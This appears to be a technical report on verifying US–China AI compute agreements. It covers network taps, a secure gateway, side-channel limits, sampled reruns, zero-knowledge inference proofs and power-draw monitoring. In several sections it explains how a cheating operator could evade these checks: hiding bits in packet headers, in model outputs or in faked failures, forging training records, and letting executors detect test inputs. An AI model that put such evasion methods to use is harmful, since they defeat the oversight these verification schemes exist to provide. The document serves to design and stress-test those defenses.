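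American companies that want to check one another could reasonably start with the chipmakers' signatures, since a court can punish a chipmaker that lies. For an agreement between Washington and Beijing before 2030, Cankaya's approach is the most realistic because it works with the chips that data centers already have, though it would depend heavily on guards. Better enclosures could reduce the need for guards in the 2030s, but Petrie and Aarne estimate that developing them could take up to eight years after a chipmaker starts work.

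## Record data-center traffic without a shared trusted chip

Cankaya's design records the traffic on the cables and leaves the AI chips unchanged. Suppose an American company runs a data center in Virginia, and China is the verifier. A customer asks the company's chatbot for help with a tax form. China wants to be able to check, perhaps months later, that an approved model wrote the answer. The company wants China to learn nothing about the customer, the model or the software. The design assumes that the AI servers can communicate with the outside world only through monitored cables.

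### Follow one request

On its way to the servers, the tax question passes through a *network tap*, a device that copies the traffic on a cable. China supplies the tap. It handles one continuous stream of bytes, in which the question sits among other customers' messages, file transfers and engineers' logins. The recording works like this:

1. The tap divides the stream into groups of packets, the small parcels in which networks send data, and hashes each group. It later does the same with the answer.
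2. The hashes leave the tap through a glass fiber, and an optical splitter gives the company and China the same signal. The tap sends no timestamps, because their last digits could carry a hidden message. Each side notes when the hashes arrive.
3. The company hashes its own copy of the traffic and confirms that the tap sent those hashes and nothing else.
4. The company stores the traffic in readable form, or stores what it needs to regenerate it byte for byte.
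5. The company adds an entry to its *manifest*, the list of which recorded traffic belongs to which piece of work.

China now has a commitment to the traffic but cannot read the traffic itself. It needs the manifest because the hashes do not start and end where the answers do. Suppose each hash covers 150 packets, each packet carries one token, and the chatbot sends an answer of 120 tokens followed by one of 70. The first hash covers the whole first answer and 30 tokens of the second, and the next hash begins with the remaining 40. The manifest has to record which hashes cover each answer so that the company can find the right data later. China can check these entries against the data, so it does not have to trust the manifest.

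Weeks later, China picks some hashes at random, including the one that covers the tax answer. The company feeds the matching traffic and manifest entries into a sealed room in the same data center. The room holds at least three small groups of computers: one that China trusts, one that the company trusts and one from a third party. Each group checks that the traffic produces the recorded hash, reruns the work on the declared model, and tests the result against the agreement's rules. If all the groups agree, the room releases their verdict. When nothing is wrong, the verdict may be just a list of the hashes that passed.

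The company fails the check if it cannot produce data that matches a hash. If the data matches but the rerun gives a different answer, the company may have lied about the model or there may have been a technical fault, so the two sides have to investigate. If the groups of computers disagree with one another, the room releases nothing and the disagreement needs investigating.

### Let each side watch the other's devices

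The company worries most about the Chinese tap, which handles the company's secrets, but the splitter lets the company see everything the tap sends. Either side can take a splitter to a laboratory, and Cankaya wants splitters that technicians can swap while the network is running.

China's tap could hide a message in a correct list of hashes by varying the timing or wavelength of its light. The company therefore passes the tap's output through its own equipment, which converts the light into an electrical signal and then sends the same bits as new light, in batches or at random moments. The company could change the hashes at this step, so a second splitter returns a copy of the new signal to China's tap, which compares it with the hashes it sent.

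China also has to send its list of chosen hashes into a room full of the company's readable data, and an ordinary cable could carry that data out. The design therefore uses a *data diode*, a link that carries signals only one way because the sending end has no receiver and the receiving end has no laser. The company can put splitters on this link too, to detect any light traveling the wrong way.

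The room releases only a verdict that all the computers agree on, so China's computers cannot leak the company's code, and the company's computers cannot approve a forbidden model by themselves. The method fails if all the computers have the same flaw, so they need to come from different suppliers and run largely different software.

China could still leak information by programming its computers to disagree deliberately. For example, they could disagree only when the data shows that the company uses a certain training method, and China would learn this from the missing verdict. Each deliberate disagreement can leak one bit, so the two sides have to agree in advance on how many disagreements they will tolerate.

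### Why the taps go on the front-end network

A data center has several networks. The *front-end network* carries questions, answers, files and engineers' commands between the servers and the outside world. The *compute network* connects the AI chips to one another and carries gradients during training.

Front-end traffic is small. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* considers a group of 256 H100s that produces 385,000 tokens a second, a rate based on figures from DeepSeek. Chatbot services send each token with about 250 bytes of labels, so the answers use less than 0.8 gigabits per second (Gb/s). A cheap network card can handle 10 Gb/s. A site with 200,000 GPUs would send out about 600 Gb/s. If the real traffic were 100 times as large, the parts for the taps would cost about $885,000, or 0.01% of the $9.3 billion cost of xAI's Colossus 1 data center.

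The front-end network also tolerates delay. A model takes 10 to 100 milliseconds to produce each token, so customers would hardly notice a tap that held packets for a few milliseconds. The traffic is mostly text, which a checker can match to a particular request, whereas a gradient is a table of numbers that means little unless the checker knows which model and training step it came from.

The compute network is far harder to record. The same 256 GPUs can exchange up to 204,800 Gb/s with other groups, more than 250,000 times their front-end traffic and too much to store in full. Chips in a training run also wait for each other's gradients, so a tap that delayed traffic would slow the whole run. The tap would therefore have to be a splitter, which adds no delay but diverts 5% or 10% of the light. With standard cabling, many short links have so little light to spare that a splitter would make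 them unreliable. Operators could fix this by installing stronger optics, which would add about 1% to the data center's cost.

Glass splitters cannot tap the copper cables that connect the 72 GPUs in Nvidia's NVL72 rack, because copper carries electrical signals. A copper tap would need help from the companies that make the switches or signal boosters, and Cankaya expects it to take at least a year to reach manufacturing. Google connects more than 9,000 of its chips in a single pod, so a developer could train a frontier model inside one pod without sending any gradients through a tap between pods.

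Cankaya therefore proposes recording samples of the compute network's traffic at random moments. Every optical cable between groups of 256 GPUs would have a splitter, and an optical switch would connect one cable at a time to a recorder. This would cost about $25,000 per group, or 0.2% of the group's price. The company would have to match each recorded gradient to a declared training step. If a secret run used the cables 1% of the time, 500 random samples would have a 99% chance of including some of its traffic.

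Front-end taps make it hard to get the results of secret training out of the building, but they cannot stop the training on their own. A company that expected the agreement to collapse could leave a finished model on the site's disks until then. Cankaya's second priority is tapping the storage network to record when servers load or save a model, at an estimated 0.3–0.5% of the data center's cost. Periodically wiping the servers' memory would also help.

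Taps are also hard to combine with enclaves. A company that encrypts its internal traffic can normally keep the keys and hand them over in the sealed room. If an enclave holds the keys, the company might be unable to decrypt its own recorded traffic. Most AI data centers do not encrypt the links between their chips today, but Nvidia is moving toward encrypting more of them.

### The Secure Gateway Device

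A cheating prover could send hidden data past a simple tap. Every packet begins with a *header*, which holds addresses and other delivery information, and the sender can choose some of its values freely. If the sender chooses between ports 5000 and 5001 for each connection, each choice can carry one bit. At 1,000 connections a second, that adds up to about 10 megabytes a day. Recording the headers would not help, because no rerun can show which port the sender should have chosen.

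Security researchers close this gap with an *active warden*, a device that rewrites traffic as it passes. Earlier wardens had one owner who trusted them. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, specify a version for two parties who distrust each other, which they call the Secure Gateway Device. It would stand just inside the point where the company decrypts traffic from the internet. Each packet would go through four stages:

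- *Shared random numbers.* The warden needs unpredictable values for the headers, because an attacker who could guess them might hijack a connection. Each side's device commits to a random number, and then both reveal their numbers. The gateway compares the numbers bit by bit and writes 1 where they differ, so 0110 and 1010 give 1100. Neither side can steer the result. The devices do this in advance, so packets don't have to wait.
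- *Rewriting.* The warden replaces the free values in the header with the shared random numbers and sets any padding to zero. It keeps a table of the original values so that replies still reach the right customer. Both sides see the rewritten packets through splitters and can check that the warden used the agreed numbers.
- *Re-timing.* The device holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, which removes messages hidden in the gaps between them.
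- *Hashing.* A processor that the verifier trusts hashes the contents without the headers. The hashes leave through the company's re-timing equipment, with splitters on both sides of it.

Nobody has built the device. Cankaya and colleagues tested the logic in a Python simulation that handled about 39 million bits per second, roughly 2,500 times too slow for one ordinary 100 Gb/s cable. They point to existing hardware that does parts of the job at full speed. A research team has built a warden for 100 Gb/s traffic, and a programmable chip costing about $4,000 could hash 410 Gb/s with 13% of its circuits. The German stock exchange uses 60 commercial taps to record trading. Cankaya and colleagues expect a small team to need a few months to build a demonstration device, with parts costing less than salaries.

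Storage looks affordable. In the worst case considered, 100,000 GPUs send every token in its own packet, with 200 bytes of labels, for a year. The company would need to store about 1,260 petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). The hard drives would cost €22.5 million, less than 1% of the data center's cost. Sending several tokens per packet would greatly reduce the storage needed.

The two sides also have to decide how many packets each hash covers. With one packet per hash, the verifier would have to store 200 petabytes of hashes a year, and it might be able to guess the contents of some packets. In a month, a machine that computes 200 trillion hashes a second could try the likely sequences of up to about seven tokens. Covering 100 packets with each hash makes guessing infeasible. But if one hash covered a month of traffic, checking it would require rerunning the whole month in the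 sealed room.

### How much could still leak

A cheating company could try to communicate with its servers without using the cables. Researchers have made ordinary memory chips transmit 100,000 bits per second by radio through a concrete wall 15 centimeters thick. Hidden devices could also send signals through power lines, steel or cooling water.

In MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), a three-week survey of side channels, Cankaya estimates that defenses could limit leakage to single-digit kilobits per second. The argument relies on a formula from information theory, C = B × log₂(1 + S/N), where C is the maximum rate in bits per second, B is the width of the frequency band in hertz, S is the signal power and N is the noise power. In a band one gigahertz wide, limiting the rate to 1,000 bits per second requires noise about 1.4 million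 times stronger than the signal. The verifier can weaken the signal with steel enclosures and raise the noise with a jammer. Because the verifier knows the jammer's pattern, it can subtract that pattern from its own sensor readings and still detect a hidden transmitter.

The parts would cost an estimated $35,000 to $150,000 for each group of eight racks, or 0.1–0.5% of the price of the racks. Nobody has tested the whole defense. Power cables are the hardest part of the defense. Typical high-grade filters let low frequencies through, and 64 cables could together carry 640,000 to 4.3 million bits per second unless the verifier also jammed them.

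If the defenses limit leaks to 1,000 bits per second, a model with a trillion one-byte weights, or 8 × 10^12 bits, would take about 250 years to leak. But a 3,000-character note explaining a new training method would take 24 seconds.

Other leaks would go through the taps, inside legitimate traffic. The most serious one that Cankaya and colleagues identify hides data in the model's answers. A model normally picks each token partly at random. A checker who knows the random numbers can repeat the choice, but small rounding differences sometimes change the result, so the checker has to accept a few mismatches. A prover could choose those mismatches to encode a message, at about 0.1 bit per token. With 200,000 GPUs each producing 2,000 tokens a second, that is 40 million bits per second.

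| Path | Estimated rate | Model with a trillion one-byte weights | Note of 3,000 characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around the taps, after isolation | 1,000 bits per second | 250 years | 24 seconds |
| Hidden in the model's answers | 40 million bits per second | 2.3 days | Under a millisecond |
| Faked hardware failures that cut answers short | About 1,000 bits per day | About 20 million years | 24 days |

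The figure for answers assumes that the prover controls all the output of a fully used site. Even if the prover controlled only 1% of the output, the model would leak in under eight months. The kilobit estimate is therefore of little use until reruns can reproduce answers exactly, which would remove most of the answer channel.

The 250-year figure is also for a single path. The survey's limit applies to each enclosure, and a site with 100,000 GPUs would have about 170 enclosures of eight 72-GPU racks. If each enclosure leaked a different part of the model at 1,000 bits per second, the whole model would leak in about a year and a half. The building's walls and guards would have to stop most of that leakage.

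Limiting leakage to kilobits protects much better against theft of a large model than against secret research. A laboratory could run forbidden experiments on monitored chips and would need to send out only a sentence saying which method worked. Cankaya and colleagues accept that no gateway can block a message that short, and say that the verifier also has to check how the chips' time is used.

The sealed room needs much stricter limits because China's own programmable computers handle the company's weights and customers' data there, and Cankaya warns that a leak of even a few bits could matter. But the room might hold only three server racks, so the company can guard it far more heavily than the rest of the site.

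### What the engineers still have to solve

Cankaya published the design as a working draft and asks readers to find its mistakes. Several of the open questions could change its cost or show that it does not work:

- *Normal traffic.* The cost estimate for front-end taps assumes that all other traffic adds up to no more than 100 times the chatbot traffic. Outsiders do not know what really enters and leaves an AI data center.
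- *Unexplained data.* The design needs nearly everything that leaves to follow from what came in. Servers also send out readings such as chip temperatures and fan speeds, which nobody can recompute, so the agreement would have to limit them.
- *Incoming messages.* The gateway does not stop a company from hiding instructions to its servers in what look like customers' questions.
- *A fixed warden.* The most advanced warden so far runs on a switch that its owner can reprogram. Rival states would probably want one with its logic wired into the circuits.
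- *Alarms.* If the devices disagree, China needs to hear about it over a line that the United States could cut or alter. The taps might sign running summaries of their hashes, so that China would notice if any were missing.
- *Installation.* Somebody has to fit the taps without giving either side a chance to tamper with them, and supply them with power through cables that could themselves carry signals.
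- *Dangerous amounts.* Nobody has worked out what secret work a company could do with a given amount of hidden communication. Cankaya calls this the most important unknown in deciding whether front-end taps are enough by themselves.

Besides its pilot system, Amodo lists projects on hashing packets, designing taps and wiping memory. According to Cankaya, it is also investigating whether passive splitters work at the speeds of current data-center links. If they do, verifiers could sample gradient traffic soon and at a reasonable cost. Otherwise, verifiers would have to rely mostly on front-end taps.

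Amodo has also tried a simpler approach, building a prototype that limits how much data each tray of servers can exchange, according to *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*. Such a limit could block training across many servers without anyone recording or reading the traffic.

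## Rerun samples of the recorded work

The verifier gets hashes of the recorded work from the taps and can rerun, or *replay*, any piece of that work in the sealed room. Replaying everything would take a second data center, so the verifier can replay only a random sample.

### How many records to rerun

Suppose the verifier picks each record for rerun independently with probability p, and a rerun always exposes a false record. If the prover has filed k false records, the probability that none is caught is (1 − p)^k. With p at 0.1%, that probability is 37% for 1,000 false records and about 1% for 4,600. It is 1% when k is about 4.6/p, so a verifier that reruns a tenth as many records lets the prover file ten times as many false ones with the same chance of being caught.

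Whether 4,600 false records matter depends on how much computing each one covers. If each describes a request that kept one chip busy for ten seconds, together they cover about 13 chip-hours. A run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 720,000 chip-hours at the rate used earlier, so the prover would need about 260 million such records to hide it and would almost certainly be caught. But if the prover could declare the whole run as one record, it would escape 99.9% of the time. The agreement therefore has to limit the computing in a single record, or the verifier has to sample random chip-seconds instead of random records, so that larger jobs are more likely to be checked.

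Cankaya bases the calculation on the number of records checked instead of the share checked. If n random records all pass, the verifier can work out what share of the records might still be false. That share depends on n and hardly at all on the size of the site. The table applies Cankaya's figures to a site with 100,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, and assumes that false records cover the same share of chip time as of records.

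| Records rerun, all correct | Largest share that could be false (95% confidence) | Chips that share represents | Time for them to do 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 2,950 | 10 days |
| 300 | 0.99% | 990 | 29 days |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 300 | 96 days |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 100 | 290 days |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 30 | 2.6 years |

Ten thousand reruns would therefore give an inspector at a site of this size more than a year's warning. The verifier can also run many more checks with the same amount of compute if each record covers a single forward pass instead of a whole conversation.

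A fixed number of checks is much less likely to catch cheating that needs only a few records. At a site that produces a billion records a day, 3,000 checks would miss a single false answer 99.9997% of the time, and one answer is long enough to describe a new training method.

The verifier can return to old records for as long as the prover has to keep the data. If the verifier becomes suspicious in December, it can rerun more of October's work, possibly with better software, so a prover that cheated in October might also have to evade checks developed later.

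### Why two honest runs can differ

A mismatch is evidence of cheating only if honest reruns match, and on GPUs they often don't, because rounding makes a sum depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits. If it adds 0.004 to 1.00, it rounds 1.004 to 1.00, and adding another 0.004 gives 1.00 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and adding that to 1.00 gives 1.01 after rounding.

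A GPU adds many numbers in parallel, and the order in which it adds them depends on how the software divides the work. Inference servers process several customers' requests together in a *batch*, and the software may divide the work differently for a batch of five than for a batch of four. The model's scores for the possible next words then change slightly. If two words are nearly tied, the change can reverse their ranking, and the rest of the answer may differ.

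*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* tested how much of this variation is truly random, using ordinary inference software on rented Nvidia GPUs. Repeated runs matched to the last bit when they used the same GPU model, software versions, number format for the weights, split of the model across GPUs, and batch size. Two A100s from different cloud companies gave identical results. The number of requests in the batch affected the answer, but the text of other customers' requests never did.

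The experiments found one source of real randomness. A routine for certain compressed models let parts of the GPU add to a shared total in whatever order they finished, and that order changes from run to run. Switching to another routine removed the randomness.

Four of the five conditions rarely change while a service is running, so the prover needs to record only one more whole number per forward pass, the batch size. With that information, the verifier doesn't need the same hardware. The paper describes an emulator that runs on an ordinary processor and predicts every rounding decision of several Nvidia GPUs. It exactly reproduced a full forward pass of Qwen 3 4B, a small Chinese model. This matters between states, because China could check an Nvidia chip's work on a Chinese processor. But the emulator is a proof of concept that nobody has optimized for speed, and a slow emulator limits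 how many samples the verifier can rerun.

A company could instead change its software so that the batch no longer affects the answer. The same paper reports that this reduced throughput by about 20% at Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, in 2025. DeepSeek reported minimal overhead for its V4 models in 2026. *BlockLock* (2026) gets identical results by always running batches of a fixed shape, whatever other requests are in them. Its guarantee applies to only one combination of hardware and software, and excludes routines whose results can vary between runs.

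The remaining option is to accept small differences. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues compare each token in an answer with the prediction of a trusted copy of the model, which could expose a provider that swapped in a different model. Statistical checks can also limit the size of a message hidden in the deviations, but cannot rule one out. For inference on standard software, exact replay now appears to add little enough overhead that a verifier between rival states should insist on it. Companies' private software may be harder to replay exactly, and outsiders have not tested this.

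### Whose machines do the rerunning

If the replay runs on the verifier's machines, the verifier knows which weights and program produced the match. But those machines then hold the prover's secrets, so the sealed room needs strict limits on leaks.

If the prover's machines do the replay, the verifier sees only hashes, and nothing new can leak. But the verifier learns only that the machines can turn the recorded input into the recorded output. It can't see the program, which might be training a model or looking up a stored answer.

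Even when the verifier supplies the machines, it may not fully trust the complex AI chips inside them. Cankaya's solution is to divide the work between a simple device that the verifier can secure, the *instructor*, and a fast device that it does not trust, the *executor*:

1. The instructor receives the recorded input, the model and the answer that the prover claims the model gave.
2. It sends the input and the model to the executor but keeps the claimed answer to itself.
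3. The executor runs the model and returns a result.
4. The instructor compares the result with the claim.

A tampered executor doesn't have the answer that would pass, so it can't simply return it. The instructor only has to move data and compare bits, which a small programmable chip can do.

The prover could still cheat by answering customers with a forbidden model, declaring an approved one, and hiding a copy of the forbidden model in the executor so that the rerun matches the recorded answers. To catch this, the instructor can mix in test questions whose correct answers it already knows, perhaps from a slow emulator. An executor that always used the forbidden model would get these wrong. To pass, it would have to distinguish real cases from tests, for example by a secret mark in the customer's text, so the verifier should also wipe the executor's memory and buy the executor from a supplier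 the prover can't influence.

The instructor can also check parts of the calculation without repeating them. Most of a model's work is multiplying tables of numbers, and in the 1970s the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a quick way to check the results. Suppose the executor multiplies the table with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) by the table with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), and reports a result with rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). The instructor picks two random numbers, say 1 and 2. It multiplies the second table by them and gets 17 and 23, then multiplies the first table by those and gets 63 and 143. Multiplying the reported result by 1 and 2 also gives 63 and 143. If the executor had reported 51 instead of 50, the last number would have been 145, and the mismatch would have revealed the error.

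Multiplying two tables of 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns the ordinary way takes a billion steps, while the check takes about three million. But the check needs exact whole numbers, because with the rounded numbers that GPUs normally use, the two sides would differ slightly even when the executor was honest.

### Does a match show that the work was inference?

A training step is also a calculation with inputs and outputs, and an honest prover can repeat it exactly. A matching rerun therefore confirms that the prover described the work accurately, but the work may still break the rule.

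When the verifier reruns work on its own machines, it can read the program. However, Henry Rice proved in the 1950s that no procedure can answer questions like "does this program train a model?" for every possible program. The verifier can avoid this question by accepting only inference programs and models on an approved list.

The verifier can't read the program on the prover's machines, because it stays hidden. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* proposes a test that doesn't require reading it. The test relies on the fact that answers to customers are small and separate, while the steps of a training run depend on one another. The prover first fixes a package of weights and code with a commitment. Each later output must follow from that package, a small input and a limited amount of computing. The paper calls work with this property *compartmentalized*.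 Storing answers in the package would not help the prover, because the package is fixed before the questions arrive.

An example shows how large the gap is. Consider a model with a trillion weights that uses 100 billion of them for each token. A very long request, with a million tokens, contains about 2 megabytes of data. Processing it takes about 2 × 10^17 FLOP, at two operations per weight for each token. Suppose the verifier limits each request to these amounts of data and computation.

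Training the model on a trillion tokens, fewer than frontier developers use, would take 2 terabytes of text and about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, because training takes about three times as much computation as a forward pass over the same tokens. The prover would have to exceed the data limit by a factor of a million and the computing limit by a factor of three million to reproduce the finished weights from the fixed package.

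If the prover cut the run into pieces small enough to pass, each piece would still need as input the weights that the previous training step produced, because the package does not contain them. Together with the running averages that training software keeps for each weight, these weights come to about 10 terabytes, five million times the limit.

A cheat would therefore look for a way to describe the changed weights in 2 megabytes. Evolution strategies provide one, because a chip can generate a random change to every weight from a few bytes of instructions. But generating each change takes at least 10^12 operations for a model with a trillion weights. The computing limit therefore allows at most 200,000 changes, which is probably far too few to train a frontier model this way.

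The paper argues that no data center could pass the paper's tests during a frontier training run, even with algorithms designed to beat them. That is hard to establish for algorithms nobody has invented yet. The limits also have to allow legitimate work, and a customer who sends a video may need a thousand times more data than one who sends text. If the verifier raises the input limit to 2 gigabytes to allow video, a cheater also gets a thousand times more room for hidden updates.

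Reinforcement learning is a bigger problem, because the attempts a model generates on monitored chips are ordinary inference and pass the test. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* describes a developer that uses 95% of its computing for such attempts and calculates the weight updates in secret data centers with the other 5%. Each updated model would be a new package, so the test needs a list of approved packages. The verifier could examine each package once in the sealed room and leave customers' conversations on the prover's machines.

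### Check a permitted training run

If an agreement allows some training, the verifier has to check what the run did. The best-known early scheme came from the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit, who proposed it in 2023, in three parts:

- Firmware on each AI chip occasionally saves a fingerprint of the weights in the chip's memory, called a *snapshot*, where an inspector can later find it.
- The developer keeps a *training transcript*, with the data, code, settings and intermediate weights of every run. It has to show that a declared run produced each snapshot.
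- Governments track the chip supply, so nobody can collect a large number of chips without inspectors.

A snapshot that no transcript explained would reveal undeclared training. Inspectors would only need to check a sample of the chips. If a secret run used 1,000 of a company's 100,000 chips, a random sample of 500 would include at least one chip from the secret run 99.3% of the time (1 − 0.99^500).

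Shavit left open how to show that a transcript is genuine. An existing method, *proof-of-learning*, seemed close to an answer. Hengrui Jia and colleagues introduced it in 2021 so that developers could prove they had trained a model and not stolen it. The developer saves the weights at regular intervals, along with the data used between them. The verifier starts from one set of saved weights, repeats the training up to the next, and checks that the result is close to the saved one. Forging such a record was meant to take at least as much work as training the model.

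In 2022, however, Rui Zhang and colleagues showed how to forge a proof-of-learning record with little computation. They invented intermediate weights and adjusted the training data until a step on that data ended close enough to the next set of weights. In 2023, several of proof-of-learning's inventors published further weaknesses and called the method more broken than people thought. Its tolerance for rounding errors made forgery easier, because a forged step only had to come close to the right result.

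In 2023, Dami Choi, Shavit and David Duvenaud proposed *proof of training data*, a protocol meant to limit a forger's choices. The developer commits to the data before training and uses the commitment to set the order of the examples, so it can't search for a convenient order afterward. The verifier also tests whether the saved weights show traces of the declared data. A model usually does especially well on examples it has just seen, so weights without this effect are suspicious. These tests can miss small additions to the data, such as the few examples that might teach a model a hidden behavior.

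In 2024, Megha Srivastava, Simran Arora and Dan Boneh addressed the rounding problem by having the trainer calculate with extra digits, round the results and record how it had rounded the borderline cases. An auditor with a different type of GPU could then reproduce the training exactly. Cankaya cites another system, Verde, which fixes the order of the additions and gets identical results on several Nvidia GPUs.

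Shavit's scheme depends on the verifier trusting firmware inside the prover's chips, which is a poor assumption between rival states. Cankaya's scheme instead records the work with taps outside the chip, but still relies on committing first and replaying samples later.

Replaying training takes more resources than replaying inference. A permitted run on 10,000 chips might have 200,000 steps of ten seconds each and last about 23 days. If each save takes 10 terabytes, saving the weights after every step would fill 2 million terabytes of storage. Saving them every 100 steps would take 20,000 terabytes, which would cost about €360,000 at the hard-drive prices in the gateway estimate. But then the smallest piece the verifier can rerun is 100 steps long, and rerunning it on 72 chips would take about 39 hours. Rerunning 5% of these pieces would take 5% as much compute as the whole run. If the developer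 trained on forbidden data in ten of the 2,000 pieces, the verifier would still miss all ten about 60% of the time.

Rerunning smaller pieces takes much less computation. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a system for fine-tuning that splits the run into steps and the model into blocks of layers. The provider records and hashes the numbers that pass between blocks. The customer picks a block, loads it into an enclave and repeats only that part of the calculation. The system treats an inference request as a single step with no backward pass. It still needs an enclave that the customer can trust, but the same records could be sent to a sealed room instead. A frontier developer would have to record far more data, much of it from the compute network, where taps are hardest to install.

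### Prove the result without a rerun

A zero-knowledge proof lets the verifier check an answer without running the prover's model. The prover first publishes a commitment to its weights. For each sampled answer, it then proves that a model matching this commitment gave that answer to that question. The verifier checks the proof on its own computer and learns nothing about the weights. Because no verifier machine handles the prover's secrets, the data center no longer needs the room that is hardest to guard.

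The problem has been the amount of computation the proofs require. An early system, ZKML, took about an hour on 128 processor cores to prove one run of a model with 81 million weights. A later one, zkLLM, took 803 seconds on one A100 GPU to prove a forward pass over 2,048 tokens for a model with 13 billion weights. As recently as May 2026, *Speaking at AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) put the overhead at more than 1,000 times the computation needed for the inference.

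On November 2, 2026, Anthropic released a much faster prototype called FlashProve, developed with researchers at EPFL, MIT and the cryptography company StarkWare. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, the team tested it on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. Maverick is a *mixture-of-experts* model, which uses only some of its weights for each token, here about 17 billion out of 400 billion.

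| FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick | Result |
|---|---|
| Speed on one H100 | About 110 tokens per second |
| Size of a proof for a 1,024-token request | 18.78 megabytes |
| Time to check it on an ordinary processor | 17 seconds with 24 threads, 21 seconds with one |
| Preparation | 39 minutes per model, good for about 16 million requests |
| Extra GPU time compared with ordinary processing | About 72 times on average, 94 times at the heaviest load |

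An earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). FlashProve is more than 5,000 times as fast. The company Attestable reports 53 to 77 tokens per second on a different model but has not published its code.

At 70 to 95 times the normal cost, no company would prove every answer. Cankaya argues that it doesn't have to, because proofs become useful once a verifier can run hundreds or thousands of checks in each audit period. With FlashProve, one H100 could generate 3,000 proofs of 1,024 tokens each in about eight hours. A computer with 24 threads could check them, 24 at a time, in about 44 minutes. With the slower zkLLM, 3,000 proofs would take 28 days on one GPU, or less than seven hours on 100.

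The main objection concerns long conversations. FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens, and real requests can be a hundred times longer or more. To show that a model chose the right next word, the proof has to cover everything the model read before that word. Checking a single sampled token at the end of a 10,000-token conversation therefore requires proving the processing of all 10,000 tokens.

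The prover could avoid this by committing to the intermediate results that the model stores as it reads, and then proving only the last step. That would save most of the computing, but the prover would have to hash far more data, and a dishonest prover could use a false step to hide information in tens of kilobytes of intermediate results instead of in one word. One advantage of proving the whole conversation is that the time per word falls as replies get longer. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that checking every word of a reply took no measurably longer than checking one.

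Sampling makes the proofs practical, at least for short requests. If a company set aside 0.1% of its chips for proofs that take 95 times the normal computation, it could prove about one token in 95,000, which is more than enough to expose the hundreds of millions of false records that a large training run would need. No one has yet built a system that works for long requests.

Matching the proof to the real service is harder. FlashProve covers a version of the model that calculates in whole numbers and always picks the highest-scoring word. Ticong reports that the researchers scored 192 replies from the ordinary version and that none matched the whole-number version's first choice at every position. A company would therefore have to serve customers with the whole-number version, or the verifier would have to accept some deviations, which could carry hidden messages. Building the GPU's exact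 rounding into the proof might solve this, but Cankaya calls doing so an open problem.

FlashProve also reveals the model's architecture, though not its weights, and the time that a proof takes may leak something about the weights, according to Infobae. The team proved in the proof language Lean that a false statement cannot pass, and a slow verifier written in Lean accepts only what the theorem covers. The fast verifier gave the same result on every test, but Help Net Security notes that the team does not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the working code all describe the same system. Anthropic calls FlashProve a research prototype and has not announced plans to use it in its own products.

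Proofs of training are less developed. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) proposes proving each step of a fine-tuning run and combining the proofs into one that links the starting weights to the final ones. The proof also covers rules the developer has committed to, such as which data it may use and how much of each kind. Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026) argue in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that such proofs could work for the largest training runs, although other analysts have judged them impractical at that scale.

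The cost would again depend on how much of the run was sampled. If proving a training step cost 100 times as much as performing it, a developer willing to add only 1% to the cost of its run could prove one step in 10,000, or 20 of the 200,000 steps in the run described above. Those 20 proofs would have an 88% chance of exposing a developer that had falsified a tenth of the steps, but only an 18% chance if it had falsified 1%. Splitting each step into the work of its 10,000 chips would allow 200,000 proofs for the same money, enough to expose almost any falsification large enough to matter. The developer would then have to commit to the gradients that the chips exchange in every step.

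## Measure the chips and limit what they can do

Reruns and proofs require the prover to keep records of its work and open some of them. A verifier can also check chips without reading any data, by measuring the electricity they use. It can make training impractical by restricting the cables between racks and erasing the chips' memory. These methods expose far less of the prover's model and its customers' conversations than a rerun does.

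### How much work a power meter can rule out

Every operation uses energy, so the reading from a meter on a chip's power cable gives an upper limit on how many operations the chip did. The limit is loose because the energy per operation varies. Arithmetic on shorter numbers uses less energy, as does keeping data close to the circuits that use it, and the prover controls both. If the declared work could take anywhere from 60 to 100 kilowatt-hours, a prover could do it with 60 and use the other 40 for hidden work without making the total implausible.

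In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham measured this range on Nvidia A100 chips. With only the power reading, a verifier could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the chip's capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because they count capacity in the number format the prover declares, and hidden work can use a faster one. That is a theoretical worst case, but a schedule designed to keep total energy use unchanged hid at least 41%.

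Under the tightest restrictions the researchers considered, the bound fell to 5.9% when the verifier could rerun the declared work at the clock speed and voltage it had observed. At a site with 100,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 operations per second, 5.9% of capacity could perform 10^24 FLOP in about two days. An energy total is therefore useful for checking other evidence but much too coarse to enforce a limit like the one in MIRI's draft treaty.

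### Recognize training by its current

The pattern of a chip's power draw over time reveals more than its total energy use. During training, the chip does arithmetic at full speed in the forward and backward passes, then mostly waits for memory during the update, so its power dips. The chip's own sensors can record this pattern, but the prover controls the software that reads them and could use it to replay old readings. A verifier would do better to clamp its own probe around the power cable.

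Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, did this with one Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings of the chip as it ran 17 open models and 25 other kinds of work. A program trained on labeled examples distinguished training, inference and non-AI computing with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not seen before.

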